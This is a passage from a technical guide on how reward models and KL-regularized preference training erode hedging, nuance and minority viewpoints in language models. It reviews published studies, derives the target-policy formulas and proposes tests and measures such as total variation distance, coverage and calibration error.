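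Under a KL penalty, two reward models that rank answers the same way can train different language models, because training depends on how much higher one answer scores than another, as well as which one scores higher. This contradicts Yang's further claim that any two such reward models would train identical language models.

Prompting did not correct the mismatch. Yang tried adding a short biography, telling the reward model to answer as a member of a group, and including a survey question whose answer revealed the group. The effects were small, between 0.064 and 0.148 on a standard scale, and most reward models matched the groups better without these prompts. With them, two models became more likely to reward stereotypes. This is a problem for steerable pluralism, because a developer who trains a model to argue for tax cuts on request needs a reward model that scores those arguments higher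 when the user asks for them. An easy check is to score the same two answers after a request to argue for tax cuts and again after a request to argue for a higher minimum wage, and see whether the higher-scoring answer changes, as it should.

Yang collected most of the data in 2024 using multiple-choice questions, so the results might not hold for newer reward models or for written arguments. The study also compares groups of people, and each group holds both popular and unpopular opinions. To test how a reward model scores a minority opinion itself, a developer can write an answer supporting each policy, make the answers equally long and well argued, and have each policy's supporters check the answer for their side.

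Even then, the right gap usually isn't zero. If raters choose the tax-cut answer over the minimum-wage answer 10% of the time, the votes imply a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx-2.2$$

A reward model with a gap of −3.5 would predict that tax cuts win only 3% of the time. The extra 1.3 points would count as a hidden penalty because those votes don't justify them. If the less popular answer is penalized this way on many unrelated topics, the reward model probably undervalues minority opinions in general. If the penalty appears only with tax cuts, the reward model may have a political leaning, or the arguments in that pair may have been weak.

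### Answers that divide raters

A developer also needs to know whether scores become less reliable when people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests based on real conversations, with 15 answers to each, and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. For another 500 pairs of answers, 25 people said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. They compared these ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models, using each language model's own probabilities as its scores.

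All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less closely on answers that divided raters and on answers that people considered similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models can give quite different scores to answers that people like equally, which would lead training to favour one of them.

The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlations tend to fall when the items being compared vary less. Height predicts weight poorly among people of about the same height. Choosing answers of similar quality reduces variation directly, and choosing disputed answers may also reduce it, since disagreement pulls average ratings towards the middle of the scale. Some of the samples were also small, such as the most disputed 2% of 750 answers, which is only 15 answers.

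For a better comparison, a developer with 25 ratings per answer can split the raters into groups of 12 and 13 and measure the correlation between the two groups' average ratings. If that correlation falls as much on disputed answers as the reward model's does, the reward model isn't causing the drop. If it stays high while the reward model's falls, the reward model is missing something that people agree on.

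Jiang and colleagues also found that different models often give similar answers. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models and measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models typically scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

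Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them look similar even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original paper reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Neither paper has a usable sample of human answers, so this evidence can't show whether models are more repetitive than people.

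The individual answers are more useful than the similarity scores for testing a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models. About 90% compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer images, such as a thief or a weaver. A test that used only a few sampled answers would therefore mostly compare river metaphors with each other. To find out how the reward model scores an unusual answer, a developer has to write one or ask a model for one.

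### A test for nuance

None of these studies tests nuance on its own, but Fein and colleagues' results on length are relevant because qualifications make answers longer. They had reward models choose between a correct and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. When the correct solutions were about 170 words long, the four newer models chose correctly 75% to 85% of the time. When the researchers expanded the correct solutions to about 480 words, these models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 71%, while DeBERTa's rose from 50% to 84%. A reward model could therefore score a qualified answer lower or higher simply because of its length.

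To separate the two effects, a developer can score four versions of the same claim:

- A: "The minimum wage should rise."
- B: "The minimum wage should rise, but slowly where pay is low, because a sudden rise costs jobs there."
- C: "The minimum wage should rise, and quickly where pay is low, because a sudden rise helps workers there."
- D: "The minimum wage should rise, but slowly where streets are wide, because a sudden rise costs jobs there."

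B, C and D are all 18 words long, and none of them contains "might" or "probably", so expressed uncertainty doesn't affect the result. The gap between C and A shows the effect of extra length and detail, while the gap between B and C shows the effect of a qualification at equal length. B should score clearly higher than D, because the width of streets has nothing to do with wages. If it doesn't, the reward model may be responding to the word "but" regardless of what follows it.

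Suppose C scores 0.6 below A, and B scores 0.1 below C. Someone who compared only A and B would attribute the whole 0.7 gap to nuance, although 0.6 of it comes from length. B and C also recommend different policies, so the developer should repeat the test with claims on the other side, such as "The minimum wage should stay as it is, except where rents have doubled". About 200 topics would be enough to estimate each average gap to within 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1.5.

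Two-sided answers need a slightly different design. For each open question, the developer writes one answer with two reasons for a policy, one with two reasons against it, and one with a reason on each side, all of the same length. The effect of balance is then

$$\Delta_{\text{balance}}=r(y_{\text{both}})-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(y_{\text{for}})+r(y_{\text{against}})\big]$$

Averaging the scores of the one-sided answers cancels out the reward model's preference for one of the policies. If the answer in favour scores 2.0 and the answer against scores 0.4, a balanced answer that scores 1.2, their average, shows no penalty. A balanced answer that scores 0.3 is below both, which suggests that the reward model penalises balance itself.

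The set should also include settled questions, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun. On these, a two-sided answer should score lower than a correct one-sided answer, and a reward model that scores balanced answers higher on every question would train the language model to give false balance. For the open questions, the developer can show raters the same answers and ask which would be most useful to someone who hasn't decided. If raters often choose the balanced answer but the reward model rarely scores it highest, the penalty didn't come from those raters' preferences.

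### When a penalty on hedging is deserved

Some hedged answers should score lower than plain ones. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think two and two make four" is less useful than "Two and two make four", so the required order puts a plain correct answer first.

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about capital cities to measure how much needless hedges hurt users' decisions. An imaginary AI agent answered 50 questions, and players chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. When the agent hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

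In a second version, the agent hedged five correct answers early in the game, and players' success fell to 66% in that part. In a third, it sounded certain about five wrong answers, and success fell to 76%. Needless hedges did more harm at first, but once the agent's hedges matched its accuracy again, players who had seen them recovered to 98%, while those who had seen confident errors reached 86%. Each version had 25 participants, and the researchers left out the worst-performing fifth as possible spammers.

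In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that has stopped hedging will therefore sound confident even if it never says it is certain.

A penalty makes sense when an answer is almost certainly right, but it should shrink and eventually become a bonus as the risk of error grows. Let $k$ be the reward that a hedge costs on a correct answer and $b$ the reward that it adds to a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $p$, hedging raises the expected reward when

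$$(1-p)\,b>p\,k \quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{b}{k+b}$$

provided that $k$ and $b$ are both positive. With $k=1$ and $b=3$, hedging pays when the chance of being right is below 75%. For most of the uncorrected reward models and question sets in the study by Fein and colleagues, a hedge usually lowered the scores of wrong answers too. In those cases, hedging doesn't pay at any level of confidence. Rewards that pay for calibration, covered in the section on changing the training objective, set these two amounts deliberately.

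A developer can check for this by running the hedge test on two sets of questions. One contains claims the language model gets right at least 98% of the time, the threshold in the earlier specification. The other contains claims it gets right about half the time. A penalty for hedging is acceptable in the first set, but even a small one is a fault in the second.

Evasive answers also deserve a penalty, but they can look much like useful hedges. Asked whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, a model might reply "There are many views on this, and it depends on the circumstances", which doesn't help the user. "Probably a little, but this rise would be larger than any before it" gives an estimate and a reason to doubt it. The test should include both kinds of answer. If the reward model scores them equally low, removing the hedging direction might raise both scores. It would be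 better to add comparisons in which the useful hedge is preferred to the evasive answer, so that the reward model could learn the difference.

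## How optimisation turns a small penalty into a large loss

Suppose a reward model scores hedged answers 0.1 points lower than plain ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the plain answer only 52.5% of the time. Yet a language model trained on those scores could lose most of its hedges. How many it loses depends on β, how often the reference model hedges, and how long training lasts.

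### The policy that training aims for

The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any one prompt $x$, it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

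$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$, which is also the policy DPO targets. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity to describe training as matching a target distribution, not simply collecting reward.

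Dividing the target probability of one answer by that of another removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model sets the starting odds between two responses, and training multiplies those odds by exp(reward gap / β). The effect of a gap therefore depends on its size relative to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

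### A small gap and a small β

Suppose the reference model hedges in 40% of its answers to a question, β is 0.05, and every hedged answer scores 0.1 less than every plain one. The odds of a hedged answer start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Training multiplies them by $e^{-0.1/0.05}=e^{-2}$, which is 0.135, so the odds fall to 0.090 and 8.3% of answers are hedged. If the difference in score is 0.5 instead, the multiplier is $e^{-10}$, and about one answer in 33,000 (0.003%) is hedged.

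| β | Hedges left after a gap of 0.1 | Hedges left after a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 0.45% |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0.003% | practically none |

Some developers use even smaller values of the KL coefficient. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

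Real hedged answers don't all get the same score, and the spread of scores affects how many hedges survive, as does the average. Suppose half of the hedged answers score the same as plain ones and the other half score 0.2 less. The average gap is still 0.1, but at β = 0.05 about 25% of answers would contain a hedge, nearly all of them from the half without a penalty. If the scores of plain answers vary as much as those of hedged ones, the share of hedged answers returns to 8.3%. A developer who has measured a gap should therefore apply the formula to each score as well as to the average.

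### An accurate reward model can still cause a collapse

The hedge example starts with a penalty that may be a mistake. Slocum and colleagues show that minority answers can disappear even if the reward model predicts the raters' votes perfectly. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, the fitted reward gap is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and the odds under the target policy are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

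If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, the ratio is 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises that ratio to the tenth power, which is about a million to one. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time and the minority's answer 0.0001%. At β = 1, it would give the majority's answer 80% of the time.

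The same calculation works for more than two answers if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices. In the imagined survey on inequality, if the reference model is equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, the trained model would answer with the minimum wage, which has 55% support, more than 99.99% of the time. It would answer with job training, which has 20% support, about 0.004% of the time, and with tax cuts, which have 10%, about once in 25 million answers.

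The answer that comes to dominate needn't be the one most people prefer. In the earlier example with invented satisfaction scores, the job-training answer had the highest fitted reward although most raters preferred the minimum wage. If the reference model gave each answer equally often, training with β = 0.1 would produce the job-training answer about 92% of the time, the minimum-wage answer about 8% of the time, and the answer that presents all four policies about once in 10,000 times.

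Wording loses variety in the same way. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that raters like almost equally. A 55/45 split in raters' preferences becomes an 88/12 split in the model's output at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the model almost never uses the less preferred word.

### A reference model that is already skewed

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine a different distortion, which can appear even at β = 1. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 1% of the time and its only rival 99% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer the rare one. Their formula gives odds of

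$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.015$$

so the trained model gives the preferred answer about 1.5% of the time. Training moved the probability in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this distortion preference collapse, because the model virtually disregards some people's preferences. Here the neglected group is actually the majority of raters.

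A smaller β would let the preferred answer catch up, but it would damage the 80/20 case.

| β | Answer that 20% of raters prefer, starting at 50% | Answer that 60% of raters prefer, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 37% |
| 0.05 | less than one in a trillion | 97% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% |

No value of β makes both columns match the raters' own shares. The second column would reach 60% at about β = 0.08, but the first is almost zero there. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the value of β at which any two answers become equally likely, which is the difference between their rewards divided by the difference between the logarithms of their reference probabilities. In one of their simulations, the answer with the higher reward had the lower starting probability, and the formula put the switch from one favoured answer to the other at β = 0.132. As expected, the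 simulated policy favoured the answer with the higher starting probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

Xiao and colleagues also checked how skewed real reference models are. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may explain this, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If one answer has 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, it is about a million times less likely.

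The finding is therefore weak evidence of skewed opinions. A view's share of the answers is the total probability of all the texts that express it, so a view could have a 50% share even if each text is extremely improbable. To apply the formula to viewpoints, a developer should sample many answers from the reference model, sort them by the policy they recommend, and use those shares as the starting odds.

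### How the loss builds up during training

Training approaches its target gradually. In an idealised version, each step multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step changes the log-odds between two answers by $\eta$ times their reward gap. If a hedge lowers the log-odds by 0.1 a step, they fall in a straight line, although the percentage of hedged answers drops quickly at first and then tails off.

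A KL penalty opposes this movement more strongly the further the model gets from the reference. In the same idealised version, the change in log-odds at each step becomes

$$\eta\,\big[\Delta-\beta(\ell_t-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, $\ell_t$ is the current log-odds and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the reference model. Movement stops when the log-odds have changed by $\Delta/\beta$, which is exactly the target derived above.

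The speed also depends on the algorithm. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse ordinary gradient ascent without a penalty. They write in the abstract that the log-odds change linearly with the reward difference, but in their theorem the rate also depends on each answer's current probability. For two answers with reward difference $\Delta$, one of which has probability $p$, the rate is $2p(1-p)\Delta$. The fall therefore slows as an answer becomes rare, because the model seldom produces it and so seldom gets feedback on it.

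This table compares the three versions for a gap of 0.1, with the speeds set so that the log-odds start falling at the same rate.

| Steps | Idealised update, no penalty | Idealised update, β = 0.05 | Gradient ascent, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 19.7% | 23.0% | 22% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 12.2% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.45% | 9.5% | 6% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |

These steps don't correspond to any fixed number of real updates. After $T$ steps without a penalty (the first column), the idealised policy equals the target for $\beta=1/(\eta T)$. With $\eta=1$, stopping after 10 steps leaves as many hedges as training to the end at $\beta=0.1$, and stopping after 50 steps leaves as many as training to the end at $\beta=0.02$.

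Sinha and colleagues tracked training on a much simpler task than conversation. A policy moved across a grid to one of two endpoints that earned the same reward, with 35 possible paths to the first and 7 to the second. They trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sample against others in the same group, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. The policy reached both endpoints early in training, but later almost all of its samples ended at the first. If all 42 paths had remained equally likely, a sixth of the samples would have ended at the second.

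That curve shows more loss than the target formula predicts, since equal rewards shouldn't change the odds. Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss to larger updates for what the policy already does often. Small groups of samples may also contribute, because the algorithm can't reinforce an answer it hasn't sampled, and an answer with a 3% share is missing from a group of 16 about 61% of the time. The experiment used a toy grid and no human preferences, so it can't show how quickly a chatbot stops hedging.

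Developers can plot the log-odds of a hedge over the course of training by saving copies of their model at regular intervals and sampling 1,000 answers from each to the same prompts. If the line is still falling steadily when training ends, more training would remove more hedges. If it has levelled off, they can compare the final share of answers that hedge with the share predicted from the measured reward gap, to see whether the reward model accounts for the whole loss.

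### Repeated rounds

The loss can grow further if a developer collects new comparisons using the trained model and trains again. Suppose each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and keeps the same rewards and β. The exponents then add, so $n$ rounds at β have the same target as one round at β divided by $n$.

The candidate sets change too. To learn how raters feel about hedges, a developer needs pairs in which one answer hedges and the other doesn't. The table assumes 10,000 pairs sampled independently, a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05. The last column shows how precisely, at 95% confidence, the developer could estimate the gap from those pairs.

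| Model that supplies the candidates | Answers with a hedge | Pairs with one hedged answer | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 40% | 4,800 | ±0.06 |
| After one round | 8.3% | 1,520 | ±0.10 |
| After two rounds | 1.2% | 240 | ±0.25 |
| After three rounds | 0.17% | 33 | ±0.68 |

Ten thousand pairs are enough to tell a gap of 0.1 from zero when the candidates come from the original reference model, but not after two rounds of training. If raters then began to like hedges slightly, the change would be hard to detect in the data. Casper and colleagues warned of this kind of error.

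These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. A real reward model also learns about hedges from other prompts, so its penalty for hedging could grow or shrink between rounds. Still, the figures are a reason to measure every round's KL penalty from the original reference model. If the rewards didn't change, hedges would then stay at 8.3% in every later round. Explicitly requesting hedged candidates, as suggested earlier, would keep the comparisons informative.

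### What causes the collapse

Researchers largely agree on the target formula but disagree about which part of it to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because it does two jobs at once:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $H(\pi)$, is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. The second term favours answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β multiplies both terms, lowering it to let the model move away from the reference also weakens the incentive for variety.

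Xiao and colleagues also blame the penalty, but their objection is that it carries over the reference model's skew. That problem gets worse as β rises, while the one Slocum and colleagues describe gets worse as β falls.

Removing the KL penalty would not solve either problem, because the model would then give only the top-scoring answer, even after the 51/49 vote that Xiao and colleagues use as an example. If the reference model gave both answers equally often and β were 0.1, the trained model would give the majority's answer 60% of the time. The penalty therefore protects the minority in this case, compared with having no penalty. It is still open to the valid criticism that one number controls both variety and closeness to the reference. Both groups propose remedies that treat entropy separately, which the section on changing the training objective covers.

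In the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty, which together define the training target. A model that collapses may therefore have correctly learned the target that the objective defines, in which case a better algorithm would only reach the same result more reliably.

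GX-Chen and colleagues also show that, with either direction of the KL divergence, the target can have one dominant answer or several, depending mainly on β and on the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's answers, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's. They therefore dispute the common expectation among researchers that the reverse KL will settle on one kind of answer and the forward KL will cover them all.

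The direction still makes a large difference to an answer with a penalty. Under the forward KL, the target is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the hedge example with a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.05, this leaves 3.8% of answers with a hedge, compared with 0.003% under the reverse KL. A low-scoring answer loses probability roughly in inverse proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. The same property would preserve more bad answers as well. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO and some other methods may have estimated the forward KL by accident, so a developer should check which version the code uses before predicting a loss.

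Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, blame the goal of maximising expected reward. Expected reward weights each outcome's reward by its probability, so frequent outcomes have more influence on each update and become more frequent still. In this account, the KL penalty only opposes the collapse. The paper overstates its case by calling collapse inevitable even when training includes a KL penalty. With the penalty, the log-odds of two answers stop moving once they have changed by $\Delta/\beta$. By then the minority's answer may have almost no probability left, but a large enough β can keep its probability close to where it started.

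The feedback described in the paper matters when several answers are equally good and others are worse. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad one has 20%. Under plain gradient ascent, both good answers take probability from the bad one, but the more common one gains faster. Its lead grows more slowly as the bad answer disappears. If all three rewards were equal, the probabilities wouldn't change, because updates depend on how far each reward is from the average. The paper's statement that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards is therefore true only if there is also a worse answer or random variation in sampling.

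Sinha and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on puzzles with many valid solutions. In one set about cause and effect, ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty recovered 16.0% of the valid solutions. Keeping the penalty but dividing each reward by how often its outcome had appeared in the group raised this to 43.9%. This supports changing the reward term but doesn't settle the dispute. Dividing the rewards also changes the target, so GX-Chen and colleagues could explain the same result.

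The account based on the whole target fits the worked cases best, because it explains both why the minority answer disappears at a small β and why the popular one stays rare at a large β. Feedback during training helps explain why a model might overshoot that target. A developer trying to restore the missing answers can ask which of the four ingredients would have to change.

### Does "never zero" prevent collapse?

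One reply is that the model cannot collapse onto one answer or a few under a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof from the target formula. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then so does the target, since an exponential is never zero.

In the 80/20 case, the minority's answer still has a probability of about one in a million, but in practice it almost never appears. A tester would need to sample about 730,000 answers to have an even chance of seeing it once. If hedges have a probability of 0.003%, an even chance of seeing one takes about 23,000 answers, or more than six years for a user who asks ten questions a day.

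The settings used to generate text can turn a low probability into zero. In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues used top-p sampling with a cut-off of 90%, which limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%. If 8.3% of answers are hedged and open with "I'm", and the rest open with "The", then "The" has a probability of 91.7% at an ordinary temperature. It reaches the cut-off alone, so the model never hedges.

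The proof also concerns the best possible policy, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman illustrates the danger with five possible answers, of which three are valid and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. One candidate policy gives valid answers 93% of the time and keeps them in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. Another gives valid answers 98% of the time but gives one particular answer 88% of the time. The probabilities he lists imply that the more varied policy scores higher at β = 0.1, but the concentrated one scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

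If the ideal distribution were available, it would beat both. Dymetman argues that real models usually can't represent it, and that lowering β then pushes them towards a few valid answers. His toy example shows that a guarantee about the optimum doesn't automatically extend to the trained model.

### When no collapse follows

If two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps their odds from the reference model, whatever the value of β. Hedges that start at 40% and carry no penalty would stay at 40%. In practice, the gap between rewards only has to be small compared with β, since a gap of a tenth of β changes the odds by about 10%. But equal rewards also keep rare answers rare, so a view that the reference model expresses 1% of the time stays at 1%. The grid experiment and Dymetman's example suggest that training may still narrow the range of equally good answers.

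A large β limits the loss from a given penalty. Suppose an answer starts with a share of $q$ and the specification says that it mustn't fall below $f$. If its reward is lower than that of the alternatives by $\Delta$, then β must be at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

If hedges start at 40%, keeping them from falling below 20% requires a β of at least 0.10 when the gap is 0.1 and at least 0.51 when the gap is 0.5.

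But a large β also protects answers that training should remove. At β = 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer that scores one point below the alternative would fall only from 40% to 8.3%. At β = 0.1, it would fall to 0.003%. It is better to correct a mistaken penalty in the reward model than to raise β to compensate, because raising β weakens the rest of training.

Stopping early similarly leaves more hedges but also interrupts improvements that the developer wanted. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. The right stopping point also differs between views, because a larger gap causes a faster fall. A developer who chooses it by average reward alone could stop well after a minority view has gone.

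A model that collapses onto one answer loses no viewpoints if that answer contains all of them. A model that always presents the four policies on inequality, with reasons for and against each, would meet the Overton standard even if it used the same words every time. But training will only favour that answer if the reward model scores it highest, and in the example with satisfaction scores, the balanced answer scored lowest. Training on those scores would remove it sooner than either of the one-sided answers, so the developer would first have to change the raters' instructions, as described earlier.

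## Measuring what the trained model has lost

The target formula only predicts a loss, such as a fall in hedges from 40% of answers to 8.3%. To find out what happened, a developer has to give the model the same prompts before and after preference training and judge both sets of answers by the standard chosen in advance.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage: text prediction, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and any later training with checked answers. The most useful comparison is between the checkpoints just before and just after preference training.
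2. Write down the prompts, the standard and the size of loss that counts as a failure before reading any answers. Ask each question in several wordings, and repeat some with the user's own opinion added.
3. Sample 1,000 answers to each question from each checkpoint, at temperature 1 and without a top-p cut-off. Then repeat this with the settings of the finished product, because those determine what users see. For multiple-choice questions, read the probability of each option directly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, did this with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so that an option's position couldn't decide the outcome.
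4. Mix the answers from all checkpoints before anyone sorts them, and hide which checkpoint each came from. If an AI judge does the sorting, have people check a few hundred of its labels.
5. Find a prompt format that suits each checkpoint. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried three formats on every instruction-tuned model and reported the best result, so that an unfamiliar format wouldn't look like a lost ability.

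### Distance from a survey

For distributional pluralism, the simplest measure is the total variation distance between the survey and the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people who favour answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the share of the model's answers that recommend it. Suppose a model recommends the minimum wage, which has 55% support, in 99% of its answers. That is 44 points too many. The other three policies share 1% of the answers instead of 45%, so together they are 44 points short, provided that none of them exceeds its survey share. Half of 0.88 is 0.44. In other words, 44 of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the survey.

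The distance from the survey can fall even when a minority view disappears. If a reference model recommends the minimum wage in 30% of its answers, job training in 15%, a basic income in 15% and tax cuts in 40%, its distance from the survey is 0.30. Training that changes those shares to 65%, 20%, 15% and 0% reduces the distance to 0.10, even though the model no longer recommends tax cuts. Developers should therefore report the share of each view alongside the total distance.

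Small samples cause two further problems. A model that matched the survey perfectly would still show an average distance of about 0.06 in 100 answers, and about 0.02 in 1,000. And if a view doesn't appear in 100 answers, it may still have a share of up to about 3%, because

$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$$

If a view appears in none of the sampled answers, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of answers, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. Pooling 100 answers to each of 30 questions reaches that total but limits only the average rate across the questions, and the rate on any one question could still be higher.

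### Coverage within one answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, developed a measure for the Overton standard. For a question $x$ with a set $W(x)$ of reasonable viewpoints, a model's coverage is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(x)=\frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the answer represents}}{|W(x)|}$$

where $|W(x)|$ is the number of viewpoints in the set. The model's score is the average over all questions. One of their questions, about gun control, had six viewpoints. An answer that represented only stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would cover two of the six, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which would give the same answer about 0.66. The unweighted version is better for detecting the loss of minority views, because leaving out a small group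 costs as much as leaving out a large one.

The same approach can measure nuance if the list contains considerations instead of positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits what many people wrote about a question into separate claims and counts how many appear in a model's answer. A qualification such as "a sudden rise might eliminate jobs" would count as one claim. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's opinion, which is a good reason to include such prompts.

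### Hedges and the accuracy of what remains

Counting hedges isn't enough, because training might have removed only the unnecessary ones. Suppose a reference model answers 1,000 factual questions. It hedges 300 answers, of which 150 are right, and states 700 plainly, of which 630 are right. After training, it gives the same answers but hedges only 50 of them, of which 25 are right.

| | Hedged answers | Right when hedged | Plain answers | Right when plain | Right overall |
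|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 50% | 700 | 90% | 78% |
| After training | 50 | 50% | 950 | 79.5% | 78% |

Overall accuracy hasn't changed, but unhedged answers are now wrong about twice as often. A user who trusts them will believe 195 wrong answers instead of 70. If training had removed hedges only from correct answers, unhedged answers would have become more reliable.

When a model states its confidence as a number, the developer can group its claims by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

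$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$, $n$ is the total number of claims, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of the group's claims that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a model makes 600 claims with 90% confidence and 400 with 60% confidence. If 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

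### What happens to survey answers

Early evidence came from opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center survey questions, and Sorensen and colleagues discussed the narrowing of opinions in their 2024 roadmap. According to *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), survey studies from this period show that RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers.

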